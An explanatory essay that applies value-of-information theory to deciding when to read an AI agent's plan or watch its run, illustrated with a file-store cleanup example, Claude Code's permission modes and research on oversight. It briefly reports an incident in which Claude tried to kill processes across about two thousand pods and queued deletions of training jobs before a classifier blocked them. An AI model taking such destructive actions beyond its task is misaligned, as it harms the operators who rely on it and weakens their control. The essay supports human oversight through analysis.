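# The value of monitoring an autonomous agent: when observing its plan or its execution is worth the cost

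## What does a principal pay for when it watches an agent?

Monitoring an autonomous agent means observing what it plans to do or is doing, with the option of stopping it. The principal is the person or organisation that delegates the task and bears the loss if it goes wrong. The agent is the system that makes a plan and carries it out, such as a robot or an AI model that can use software tools. Economists use the same terms for a client and a lawyer, or an owner and a manager. In all these cases, delegation saves the principal work, but the principal has to do some work to monitor the agent.

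The principal may have someone else watch the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the principal, who grants the objective and the authority, from an operator who may approve, monitor or take over on the principal's behalf, and from people who are affected by the outcome but delegated nothing. The costs discussed here are the principal's. They include the wages of whoever watches, and harm to outsiders only so far as the principal has to answer for it.

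*To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a robot that has to bring an employee a coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from the reception desk. It can make two trips or carry both on one tray. One tray is quicker, and some supervisors would accept it, but others would worry about coffee spilling on the parcel. A plan is risky if running it to the end would cause a loss the principal does not accept. The one-tray plan is therefore risky for a worried supervisor and safe for a relaxed one, so riskiness depends partly on whose task it is. The worried supervisor can read the robot's plan before the first action and refuse it (a plan check), or watch the robot work and stop it when it reaches for the parcel (an execution watch). She can also do something else and not monitor the robot at all.

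Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, offers versions of all three as settings. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode in which the agent reads files and writes a proposal, while the software normally blocks edits until the user approves. Two other modes monitor execution. In manual mode, the software asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. A bypass mode lets nearly everything run without asking, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments.

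Many people choose not to watch their agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic usage study, reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20 percent of their sessions and that more experienced users give the agent even more freedom. These percentages alone don't show whether users are being careless or have sensibly judged that watching would take more effort than it was worth.

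### Two ways a look can pay

Watching an agent can change what the principal decides. The value of information is how much the expected result improves because the principal can act on what it sees, before subtracting the cost of looking. *The Value of Information in War* credits the theory to Ronald Howard of Stanford, dates it to 1966, and illustrates it with an umbrella example. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going out without an umbrella carries an expected loss of $50.

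Suppose an umbrella costs $20. Without a forecast, it is worth buying because $20 is less than the expected loss of $50. With a perfect forecast, the owner of the suit would buy it only when rain is coming, one time in ten, and would spend $2 on average. The forecast is therefore worth $18. If the only umbrella available cost $600, nobody would buy it to save a $500 suit, even if rain were certain, so an equally accurate forecast would be worth nothing.

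*The Value of Information* states the general rule that information has value only if it changes a decision. It adds that this value cannot be negative, because a decision maker can ignore what it has learned. Observing an agent therefore leaves the principal worse off only when it costs more than the information is worth.

A principal must decide whether to let an agent's plan run. Changing that decision requires both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) names as conditions for any intervention. Either can be missing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents, particularly where their actions are irreversible. For example, if permanent deletions finish within two seconds, someone watching the log can learn a great deal about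 what happened but can't save the files.

Failures of understanding can be harder to notice. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents' work, reports that they tested the code and looked over its results but failed to generate the particular evidence that could have revealed a hidden fault. If the evidence looks the same whether the work is sound or broken, the reviewer will make the same decision either way, so the review has no value, however long it took.

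Usage data give a rough hint of where observing an agent changes decisions. Anthropic says that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to permit a single action. Users may reject a plan simply because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many plans are risky. Most single actions are probably routine, so the low rejection rate for them could be correct. But a person who would approve any plan or request gets no value of information from reading it.

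Observation can also deter an agent, changing what it does because it expects to be seen. Sengupta and colleagues compare this to children who study instead of watching television because their parents may come back. In their model the robot has its own costs, for instance because it belongs to a rental service and other customers are waiting. Its execution cost is 10 units if it carries everything on one tray and 14 if it makes two trips. Two trips can still be the better choice for the robot if it is likely enough to be stopped and is penalized for not finishing the job.

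Deterrence requires more of the agent than the value of information does. The agent must have a choice of plans, consider the possibility of being observed when it chooses, and be worse off if caught. A hidden camera, for example, can supply information without deterring anyone. Whether a given AI agent meets these conditions is an empirical question, and the answer should not be assumed from the behaviour of children.

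Deterrence is also hard to detect from the monitoring record. If it works perfectly, every look finds a safe plan and never changes the principal's decision. A manager who judged the monitoring by the number of risky plans it caught would count none and might cancel it, and the risky plans would then return. The count would also be zero if the agent had been safe all along. The benefit of deterring risky plans therefore needs to be assessed separately from the benefit of catching them.

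Monitoring is worth nothing if it can change neither the supervisor's decisions nor the robot's behavior, however much it reveals. A detailed recording of the robot's trip has no value for that trip if nobody can interrupt the robot and the recording doesn't affect how it selects its plan. The recording could still have value if it helps the supervisor decide whether to use the robot next week.

### The file-store example

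Suppose a company's shared file store is full, and the company tells an AI agent to clean it up. The agent could safely remove duplicates and abandoned drafts, but a risky plan would delete files still in use. For example, the agent might propose deleting everything nobody has opened for six months, which would remove the templates the accounts department opens every January.

The danger is real enough that software makers guard against it. Anthropic says its classifier blocks by default, among other things, the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session and deletions from shared scratch directories by age or wildcard instead of by name. Anthropic also describes an internal incident in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running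 on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. One incident shows that such plans occur, but not how often. In the example, the chance that the agent's plan is risky is therefore an unknown, *p*.

The figures here are the staff hours each action or outcome adds, compared with a safe plan that finishes unobserved. A risky plan that runs to the end adds 100 hours. If the principal refuses the agent's plan, it uses the fallback, a slower but safe method in which employees go through the folders with the people who own the files. This adds 20 hours. Reading the plan adds 1 hour, and watching the run adds 4. Stopping midway adds 30 hours, of which 20 are for the fallback and 10 are for lost work, delay and restoring what the agent has already deleted.

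| What the principal does | If the plan is safe | If the plan is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Lets it run without looking | 0 | 100 |
| Reads the plan and refuses a risky one | 1 | 1 + 20 = 21 |
| Watches the run and stops a risky one | 4 | 4 + 30 = 34 |
| Uses the fallback from the start | 20 | 20 |

The last row matters because looking can be worthwhile only when the principal is unsure whether the plan is safe. A principal who is certain that it is safe should let it run, and one who is certain that it is risky should go straight to the fallback at 20 without spending an hour reading first.

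The table makes simplifying assumptions that favour the agent and the reviewer. It assumes that the reader recognises every risky plan and never mistakes a safe plan for a risky one, that the watcher always steps in before the main loss, and that the agent carries out the plan it showed. It counts the watcher's 4 hours in full even if the run ends early. It also keeps *p* the same whether or not anyone is watching, so it includes the value of information but not of deterrence.

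The order of the costs follows Sengupta and colleagues, who assume that watching a robot carry out its plan costs more than reading the plan, that stopping the robot costs more than refusing its plan (because a refused plan has done no damage), and that an unseen violation costs the most. Their figures for the office robot are 0.885 for reading the one-tray plan, 4 for watching it through and 20 for an unseen violation. This order is plausible but need not always hold. A long plan for a complicated change to a program might take an hour to read, while the run takes a minute to watch.

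The loss from refusal differs between the two cases. For the office robot it is only 0.95, because the robot can make the two trips instead. In the file store the fallback is human labour, so even a free and perfect warning saves only 80 of the 100 hours.

### Costs that are easy to miss

Reading a plan may take only an hour, but the reader may not get to it until the next morning. Until then, the agent and anyone who needs the result have to wait. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode users, among the Team and Enterprise customers that adopted it, ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a code base). This is a vendor's figure, and the people who switched to auto mode may differ from the others in other ways, so it is at most a hint of how much interruptions slow work. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the broader point that oversight can undermine the main reason for deploying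 an agent, its ability to work on its own.

Attention is scarce as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a user who has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices for accuracy and safety, and foreseeing the consequences. Each prompt takes up some of the user's limited attention, and people who approve one request after another stop reading closely. In an experiment by Sengupta and colleagues, 32 graduate students divided an hour between monitoring a robot and grading exam papers for pay, so they lost wages for every minute they watched the robot. In most workplaces, monitoring also takes time from other work, but that lost work seldom appears in the monitoring budget.

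Automated monitors save human attention but use computing. Claude Code's classifier uses a small number of extra tokens, the units of text AI companies usually charge for, on each action it reviews. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging users on its individual and Team plans for these tokens, which moved the cost from the principal to the vendor. A company that runs its own monitor still has to pay. Automated monitoring also still takes some of the user's time, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

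In the file-store example, the 1 hour for reading the plan and the 4 hours for watching the execution include all of this, with delay and computing converted into staff hours.

### Where the two looks fit into oversight

People who work with agents do more than read plans and watch runs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight work:

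- Control beforehand: developers write standing instructions and list actions that the agent may never take.
- Joint planning: developer and agent draft a plan together and split the task into small pieces.
- Live monitoring: the developer follows the agent's log or reasoning during the run and pauses or stops it when needed.
- Review afterwards: the developer reads the finished code, tests it and has the agent repair it.

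The focus here is on joint planning and live monitoring, because they include the plan check and the execution watch. In both, the principal sees part of a particular plan or run while it can still prevent the loss. Standing instructions come before there is a plan to see, and review afterwards comes once the files are gone. That last boundary is less sharp for unreleased code, because a finished change awaiting approval is still a proposal, and reviewing it works much like a plan check.

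The developers used joint planning to improve the plan as well as to check it, and a better plan is valuable even if the original was safe. The file-store numbers don't include that benefit.

The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterwards and rarely monitored a run live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is because they gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check at the end. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and most were at well-resourced firms where money and computing mattered little to their choices, so their habits are weak evidence about long runs or tight budgets. But they do suggest that live monitoring can seem not worthwhile even to people who hardly have to think about money. Intervening could also mean redoing work. One developer could not get a stray agent back on track by redirecting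 it, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start over.

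## When is an agent's plan worth reading before it runs?

A principal who doesn't read the plan can either let it run or refuse it and go straight to the fallback. Reading has value only if it improves on the better of these two options, so that option is the baseline for the calculation.

Let *p* be the probability that the plan is risky, *L* the loss if a risky plan runs to the end, *F* the cost of the fallback and *c* the cost of reading the plan. A principal who doesn't read the plan loses *pL* on average by running it and *F* by refusing it. The principal should therefore run it if *p* is below *F*/*L* and refuse it if *p* is above. In the file store, *L* is 100 hours and *F* is 20, so the threshold is *p* = 0.2.

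Now suppose a reader recognises every risky plan and never flags a safe one. Safe plans run at no extra cost, and the fallback replaces risky ones, so the average cost is *pF*, plus *c* for the reading. Before subtracting *c*, the value of the check is what it saves compared with the better unseen choice:

- Below *F*/*L*, the principal would have run the plan, so the check is worth *pL* − *pF*, or *p*(*L* − *F*). In the file store that is 80*p*.
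- Above *F*/*L*, the principal would have refused the plan, so the check is worth *F* − *pF*, or *F*(1 − *p*). In the file store that is 20(1 − *p*).

When *p* is low, reading lets the principal stop risky plans that would otherwise have run, saving 80 hours each time. When *p* is high, it lets the principal run safe plans they would otherwise have thrown away, each of which saves 20 hours of going through folders by hand.

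Reading the plan is most valuable when the principal is indifferent between running and refusing it. This happens at *p* = 0.2, where both formulas give 16 hours. The value falls to zero at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, where the principal is already certain. Reading takes 1 hour, so it is worthwhile when *p* is between 0.0125 and 0.95. In general, the limits are *c*/(*L* − *F*) and 1 − *c*/*F*. If reading took more than 16 hours, it wouldn't be worthwhile at any *p*.

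The file store's range is so wide that a rough guess at *p* is usually good enough, but that isn't true of every task. For the office robot of Sengupta and colleagues, reading the plan costs almost as much (0.885) as the safe alternative of making two trips (0.95). If the supervisor could order two trips without reading the plan, and reading cost the same whichever plan the robot proposed, then by the formulas reading would be worthwhile only for *p* between about 0.046 and 0.068. Two trips cost so little more than reading that a supervisor with any serious doubt should ask for them.

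These values are all averages. At *p* = 0.05 the check is worth 4 hours, but in 95 jobs out of 100 the reader spends an hour and changes nothing, and in each of the other five the check saves 80 hours. A principal who can't absorb a 100-hour loss, perhaps because the accounts department is about to file its taxes, may reasonably spend more time on the check than its average value would justify.

### The most that any check can be worth

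The value of a perfect reader is an upper limit on the value of any real one. Ronald Howard made this argument in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal an unknown quantity with certainty. The most a decision maker would pay the clairvoyant is an upper bound on the worth of any actual survey, test or expert.

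Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. With no further information, the best bid is 1.25 and the expected profit is 27/96. Learning its own cost exactly before bidding would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96, doubling it.

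The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Howard explains that the company can do more with the rival bid. If it knows the lowest rival bid, it can bid just below that price, or stay out if the price is too low to be profitable. If it knows only its own cost, it can avoid unprofitable bids but still can't tell whether it will win. The company's uncertainty about a quantity is therefore a poor guide to what it should pay to learn it.

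In the file store example, the ceiling lets the company reject some plan reviewers without testing their accuracy. Suppose a vendor sells an automated reviewer that costs the equivalent of 5 staff hours per plan, and the company believes that *p* is about 0.05. Even a flawless reviewer would be worth only 4 hours per plan, so the company can turn the offer down.

In *Value of Information Lotteries* (1967), in the same collection, Howard later remarked that few decision makers would judge a venture by its expected return alone, and he worked out the whole probability distribution of the bidder's profit. For the file store, the equivalent distribution is 95 jobs where reading the plan changes nothing and five where it saves 80 hours.

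### Why "more risk, more monitoring" fails

Reading a plan of moderate risk can be worth more than reading a very risky one. Suppose the company has three cleanup jobs that differ only in the chance that their plans are risky, which is 5%, 20% and 80%. It also has a perfect reader with one hour to spare, enough for one plan. Reading is worth 4 hours for the 5% plan, 16 for the 20% plan and 4 for the 80% plan. The company should therefore read the 20% plan, run the 5% plan and refuse the 80% plan. The three jobs then take an average of 30 hours in total. If the reader takes the 80% plan instead, the total is 42 hours.

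The 80% plan calls for the most caution, so the principal should refuse it without reading it. Reading it would mostly confirm that decision. Higher risk justifies more monitoring only up to the point where refusing a plan unread becomes better than running it unread.

Uncertainty is no better than risk as a guide to which plans to read. The principal is most uncertain at *p* = 0.5, but a perfect check is worth only 10 hours there, compared with 16 at *p* = 0.2. Even without a check, refusing is a fairly clear choice at 0.5, because running the plan would lose 50 hours on average and refusing it would lose 20.

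*The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026), a set of lecture notes on decisions with two possible states of the world, covers the geometry behind this. A graph can show how the hours lost under the principal's best choice without seeing the plan depend on *p*. In the file store, the line rises from 0 to 20 hours as *p* goes from 0 to 0.2, then stays flat because the principal refuses everything.

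Reading a plan replaces the belief *p* with a new belief, and the possible new beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, must average out to *p*. After a perfect reading the belief is either 0, where the best choice costs nothing, or 1, where it costs 20. The average cost after reading is therefore on a straight line drawn from 0 to 20 across the whole graph. The value of the check is the vertical gap between the bent line and the straight one, and the gap is widest at the bend. (Tamuz works with benefits instead of costs, so his version bends the other way.)

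Other features of the task can also raise or lower the value of reading the plan. In *The Determinants of Information Value*, Hilton (1981) brought together general results and concluded that some attributes of an information system have a consistent effect on its value, but that attributes of the decision setting and the decision maker do not. The chance of a risky plan and the cost of the fallback are both attributes of the decision setting.

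For a plan with *p* = 0.1, a perfect check is worth 4.5 hours if the fallback takes 5 hours, 9 hours if it takes 10, but only 6 hours if it takes 40. The principal may as well use a very quick fallback without reading the plan, and catching a risky plan doesn't save much when the fallback is very slow.

A larger possible loss makes the check more valuable only up to a point. With *p* = 0.1 and the usual 20-hour fallback, the check is worth 8 hours if a risky plan would lose 100 hours, 18 if it would lose 200, and still 18 if it would lose 1,000. Once the possible loss passes 200 hours, the principal would refuse the plan without reading it, so a larger loss doesn't change how much reading saves. The common argument that a possible catastrophe justifies almost any amount of inspection depends on the assumption that the dangerous action would otherwise go ahead.

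### When the principal can't refuse unseen

Sometimes a risky plan would run even if nobody read it. For example, a manager might have instructions to use the agent unless they can point to a specific fault in its plan. If they don't read the plan, it runs, with an average loss of 100*p*, however high *p* is. A perfect check is worth 80*p* at every level of risk, so in this case reading is worth more as the risk rises.

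At *p* = 0.8, the manager would gain 64 hours from a perfect check, while someone free to refuse would gain 4. But 60 of the manager's hours come from escaping the instruction, and the company could save those hours by withdrawing it. Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, found a similar effect in the upkeep of infrastructure. When regulations tie the owner's actions to an estimated probability of failure, almost irrelevant information can become significantly valuable. It is worth checking whether a rule has created the need for plan reading before doing a lot of it.

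A review rule from document processing has the same straight-line form. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, asks when a person should check the facts that software extracts from invoices and bank statements. Suppose the software has probability *q* of being right about a field, such as the amount due. A mistake costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and the field is still wrong after review with probability *r*. Accepting the field without review costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*, so review is better when *q* is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

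Suppose a wrong payment would cost $500, a review costs $5, and 1% of fields are still wrong after review. The company should then review any field with confidence below 98%. If a mistake would cost only $50, the cutoff drops to 89%, and if it would cost $5, no field is worth reviewing. Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of field.

The same logic applies to the file store, with *q* = 1 − *p*. Under Lonkar's rule, with a perfect reader, a 1-hour review and a 100-hour loss, the principal would read any plan with *p* above 0.01. The file-store limit is slightly higher, at 0.0125, because the company still has 20 hours of manual work after catching a risky plan, while Lonkar's reviewer can correct a wrong field in no time beyond the review.

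The rule compares review only with acceptance, so it has no upper limit on risk. If someone could also discard the software's output and type in the figures from the invoice, that would often be the best choice for very unreliable output.

Lonkar's result is a short piece of algebra, and the paper contains no data on how good reviewers are. It also treats *r* as a fixed number, which would be odd for a plan check, because a reader has no risky plans to miss if there are none. It makes more sense to assume that the reader misses a certain share of the risky plans, so the danger left after reading grows with *p*.

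### When the reader misses risky plans

Suppose, for illustration, that the reader recognises 60% of risky plans and never flags a safe one. (False alarms would add to the loss.) If the principal refuses the flagged plans and runs the others, 60% of risky plans lead to the 20-hour fallback and 40% to the 100-hour loss, an average of 52 hours. The expected loss from following the check is therefore 1 + 52*p* hours.

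Reading the plan with this imperfect reader is better than running it unread when *p* is above about 0.021, and better than refusing it unread when *p* is below about 0.365. With a perfect reader the limits were 0.0125 and 0.95, so imperfect detection raises the lower limit slightly and reduces the upper one by much more. For a detection rate *d*, the limits are *c*/[*d*(*L* − *F*)] and (*F* − *c*)/[*dF* + (1 − *d*)*L*].

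The lopsidedness arises because the harm from missing a risky plan depends on what the principal would have done without reading it. When *p* is low, the principal would have run the plan anyway, so a miss leaves them no worse off than not looking, apart from the hour spent reading. A miss does more harm when *p* is high, because it leads to a 100-hour loss that the principal would have avoided by refusing the plan unread.

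| Chance the plan is risky | Cheaper choice without reading | Value of a perfect check | Value of a check that catches 60% | Chance that a plan is risky after passing the 60% check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Run (5 hours) | 4 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | Run (10 hours) | 8 | 4.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | Either (20 hours) | 16 | 9.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | Refuse (20 hours) | 14 | 4.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | Refuse (20 hours) | 10 | 0 | 0.29 |
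| 0.8 | Refuse (20 hours) | 4 | 0 | 0.62 |

The values in the table are in hours, before subtracting the hour of reading. Some are zero, even though the reader catches 60% of risky plans, because reading doesn't change what the principal should do. At *p* = 0.5, 50 out of 100 plans are risky, and the reader catches 30 of them. The other 20 pass along with all 50 safe plans, so 20 of the 70 plans that pass are risky, or 29%. That is well below 50%, but still above the 20% at which the principal should stop running plans. The principal should therefore refuse every plan, flagged or not, and can skip the hour of reading.

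Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a passed plan is risky as 0.4*p*/(1 − 0.6*p*), which is the risky plans that pass divided by all the plans that pass. This reaches 0.2 when *p* is 5/13, or about 0.385. Above that, even a plan that passes is too risky to run, so reading it can't change the decision and is worth nothing. On the graph of costs, every belief the reader could end up with is then on the flat part of the line. The limit for a reading that takes an hour is lower, at 0.365, because the benefit of reading has to outweigh the hour spent.

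Reading an agent's plans can still be worthwhile when the risk is high, but only if the reader catches most of the risky ones. At *p* = 0.05, reading is worthwhile if it catches more than 25% of risky plans, and at *p* = 0.2 it needs to catch more than about 6%. The threshold rises to 77.5% at *p* = 0.5 and 95% at *p* = 0.8. A reader who misses many risky plans may therefore be adequate for a fairly trustworthy agent but useless for an untrustworthy one.

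Larger losses also make missed risks matter more. With *p* = 0.1, the 60% check is worth 4.8 hours if a risky plan would lose 100 hours, and 10.8 if it would lose 200. At a loss of 500 hours the check is worth nothing, because about 4.3% of the plans that pass are still risky and the principal should refuse any plan with more than a 4% chance of being risky. If the loss is severe enough, the principal should refuse even a plan that passes an imperfect check, even when most plans are safe.

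So far the principal has been free to refuse a plan that passed the check, though approval usually means a plan will run. If a company requires every approved plan to run, the check can do harm. At *p* = 0.5, the company would lose 26 hours on average by following the 60% check, even if reading plans took no time, but only 20 by refusing every plan unread.

This is an exception to the principle that information can't hurt a decision maker, who can ignore it. Li and Pozzi describe a related case, in which a regulation requires an expensive repair whenever the estimated chance of failure is above a threshold. An owner who tolerates more risk than the regulator, and whose estimate is just under the threshold, may turn down a free inspection, or even pay to avoid one, because the result could force a repair the owner considers unnecessary. The owner can't ignore bad news because the regulator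 sees it too, whereas the company in the file store case isn't allowed to ignore good news.

### Comparing one reader with another

The value of a check depends on *p*, *L* and *F*, but we can sometimes tell that one reader is better than another without knowing all three. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one experiment more informative than a second if, whatever actions are available, a decision maker can use the first to achieve any pattern of expected losses achievable with the second. An experiment here is anything that produces evidence, including a person reading a plan.

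Blackwell connected this to a purely statistical test, which Tamuz describes as garbling. One source of information is a garbling of another if someone who knows nothing more about the truth could reproduce the first by adding random noise to the second. Suppose a reader catches 80% of risky plans with no false alarms. A principal who ignored one in four of this reader's warnings at random would catch only 60%. Any principal could turn the better reader into the worse one this way, so the 80% reader must be worth at least as much as the 60% reader to every principal, whatever the task.

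Conversely, if one source is at least as useful as another in every possible decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for cases with two possible states and left the general case open. His proof covers the file store, which has only two states, safe and risky. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, states the usefulness condition this way: every Bayesian decision maker (one who updates by Bayes' rule) attains at least as high an expected utility with the first source as with the second.

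Many pairs of readers can't be ranked this way. Blackwell (1953) notes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that with two states, the comparison can be made using the two kinds of error, which here are false alarms and missed risks. A reader who does at least as well on both is worth at least as much for every task. If one reader catches more risky plans but another wrongly flags fewer safe ones, the choice can depend on the task. A company that hires plan reviewers by detection rate alone may therefore pick the wrong one.

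Blackwell's ordering also doesn't account for the reader's wage. The 80% reader is never worth less than the 60% reader, but whether the improvement justifies a higher wage still depends on *p* and the costs.

Adding a second reader is another way to catch more risky plans, and it can make reading worthwhile when a single reader would add nothing. At *p* = 0.5, suppose that two people each catch 60% of risky plans and that their misses are independent. Tamuz shows that evidence of this kind combines by multiplying the odds, so each reader who passes the plan multiplies the odds that it is risky by 0.4. The odds start at 1 to 1 and fall to 0.4 to 1 after one pass and 0.16 to 1 after two, which is a probability of about 14%. That is below the 20% threshold, so the principal can run the plan.

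Together the two readers catch 84% of risky plans. Following their verdicts loses an average of 16.4 hours, not counting reading time, compared with 20 for refusing. Two readings therefore save 3.6 hours, more than the 2 hours they take, while one reading alone saves nothing. Howard's bidder also gains slightly more from combining information. Knowing both its own cost and the lowest rival bid adds 29/96 to its expected profit, while the values of knowing each alone add up to 28/96.

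The gain from a second reader depends heavily on the two readers missing different risky plans. If neither works in accounts, they may both approve the plan that would delete the January templates. If they always miss the same plans, the second approval leaves the chance that the plan is risky at 29%. Someone from accounts might therefore be a more useful second reader than a more careful colleague from the first reader's team.

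Even an ideal reader is limited by what the plan contains. Howard pointed out that a real source of information can fall short of clairvoyance through chance, or through its own "incompetence or mendacity". If the plan says only that the agent will remove files nobody needs, the reader can't tell whether the January templates are among them. The agent may have left out that detail, or it may not have chosen the files yet.

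The principal can ask for a list of the files, which would take longer to read but might reveal much more. If the agent has to search the folders before deciding what to delete, though, the list won't exist until the run has started.

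## How does the cost of stopping midway change the value of watching?

Someone who watches the file-store agent at work can see which files it picks, even if the plan didn't list them. But stopping the run at that point loses 30 hours, 10 more than refusing the plan would have.

When *p* is below 0.2, the principal would otherwise let the plan run, so a perfect watcher reduces a 100-hour loss to 30 hours. This saves an expected 70*p* hours before subtracting the watcher's time. If watching takes 4 hours, it is worthwhile when *p* is above about 0.057. If stopping lost 60 hours instead of 30, watching would save only 40*p* hours and would be worthwhile when *p* is above 0.1. If stopping lost 100 hours, even a perfect watcher would save nothing.

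### What an interruption costs

The extra 10 hours for stopping the file-store agent cover lost work, delay and changes that someone has to undo.

Lost work includes what the agent has learned. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that has used 20,000 of its 75,000 tokens to explore a code base. If its user stops it and starts a fresh attempt, the replacement has 55,000 tokens left and has to explore the code again.

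A half-finished job can also be worse than either the original state or the finished one. Suppose the file-store agent is merging two customer folders. It copies the files into one folder, deletes the other, and then updates the document links that pointed to the deleted folder. If someone stops it just before the last step, the links are broken, although they worked before the run and would have worked after it.

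Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in coding agents in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. Their system stopped runs that a monitor expected to fail, then started a new attempt that could reuse the interrupted edits. Some of the stopped runs would have succeeded if left alone. Of these, 18.8% ended in failure when the system took the edits as they stood at the alarm, compared with 8.8% when it let the agent finish its next edit and waited until five steps had passed without another. Waiting is reasonable when the agent is editing a copy of some code, but it is a bad idea when the next step may be to delete the January templates.

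Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let overseers interrupt the systems so that they "come to a halt in a safe state". But a rollback needs a defined safe state to return to, as *Regulating AI Agents* points out, and someone has to specify the triggers for an automatic kill switch in advance. The file-store company could create a safe state by having the agent move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. The company would then lose less if it stopped the agent midway, and also if it let a risky plan finish.

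### When to stop

Suppose the watcher or an automated monitor raises an alarm. Let *a* be the chance that the plan is risky given the alarm, *H* the harm that stopping can still avoid, and *S* the cost of stopping. Continuing causes *aH* of avoidable harm on average, so the principal should stop if *aH* is greater than *S*, or equivalently if *a* is greater than *S*/*H*.

With 100 hours of avoidable harm and a 30-hour stop, the principal should stop the run only if *a*, the probability that the plan is risky, exceeds 0.3. The threshold for refusing a plan before it starts is only 0.2. A principal who thinks there is a 25% chance that the plan is risky should therefore refuse it beforehand, but let it continue if they reach that estimate just after the run has begun.

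Harm already done doesn't count in favour of stopping. Suppose the agent has permanently deleted files, a loss of 60 hours. Stopping can't recover those hours, so it can save at most 40, and the threshold for stopping rises to 30/40, or 0.75. If 75 hours are already lost, the principal shouldn't stop even when certain that the plan is risky, because stopping would lose 30 hours to save 25. Someone who has just discovered the damage may find this hard to accept.

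The agent's past effort is a reason to continue only to the extent that someone would have to repeat it after a stop.

The rule assumes that the loss from stopping is the same whether the plan was safe or risky. If the principal could find out that a stopped run was safe and resume it, the loss from a false alarm would be much less than 30 hours.

### False alarms when risky plans are rare

Suppose 1% of plans are risky, and an automated monitor flags 90% of the risky plans and 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 risky plans and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Of these 585 alarms, 90 (15.4%) are correct.

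An alarm raises the probability of a risky plan about 15-fold, to 15.4%, which is still well below the 30% needed to justify stopping. The principal should therefore continue, as they would have without the alarm, so the alarm is worth nothing.

A principal who acts on it anyway does worse than one with no monitor. Stopping the 90 risky runs saves 70 hours each, or 0.63 hours per run averaged over all 10,000. Stopping the 495 safe runs wastes 30 hours each, or about 1.49 hours per run on the same basis. The average loss rises from 1 hour to about 1.86.

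Catching more of the risky plans wouldn't solve this. Even if the monitor caught all of them, only 16.8% of its alarms would be correct at the same false alarm rate. The false alarm rate would have to fall below about 2.1% for obeying the alarms to be worthwhile. In general, for a detection rate *d*, it has to be below *dp*(*H* − *S*)/[(1 − *p*)*S*]. Obeying the same monitor would also be worthwhile if the share of risky plans, *p*, were above about 2.3%.

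This makes it difficult to carry a monitor's track record from one setting to another. Wang and colleagues set their monitor to interrupt about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. For one agent, built on the model Qwen3.6-27B, it caught 30.5% of the failing runs, and 76% of its alarms were correct. But about a third of that agent's runs failed anyway. If only 1% had failed, the same detection and false alarm rates would have made about 6% of the alarms correct. (Failing a coding task is also different from following a risky plan, so these rates say little about how well a monitor would catch dangerous deletions.)

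### Pausing to investigate

The principal can also pause the agent to check whether the alarm is correct. Suppose the check takes 2 hours and is always right. After an alarm, continuing loses 15.4 hours on average and stopping loses 30. Pausing loses 2 hours, plus a 15.4% chance of losing another 30 by stopping, or about 6.6 hours on average.

| Response to each alarm | Average loss per run, in hours |
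|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.00 |
| Stop the agent | 1.86 |
| Pause for 2 hours and stop only if the plan is risky | 0.49 |

The pauses take about 0.12 hours per run and preserve the 0.63 hours saved by stopping risky plans, for a net gain of about 0.51 hours. The monitor was worthless before, or harmful if its alarms were followed, but it is now useful though no more accurate. Investigating would still save time if it took less than about 10.8 hours per alarm.

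These figures don't include the cost of the monitor. Having a person watch each run for 4 hours wouldn't be justified at this level of risk, because even perfect monitoring would be worth only 0.7 hours. An automated monitor could be worthwhile if it costs less than half an hour per run and calls in a person only when it raises an alarm.

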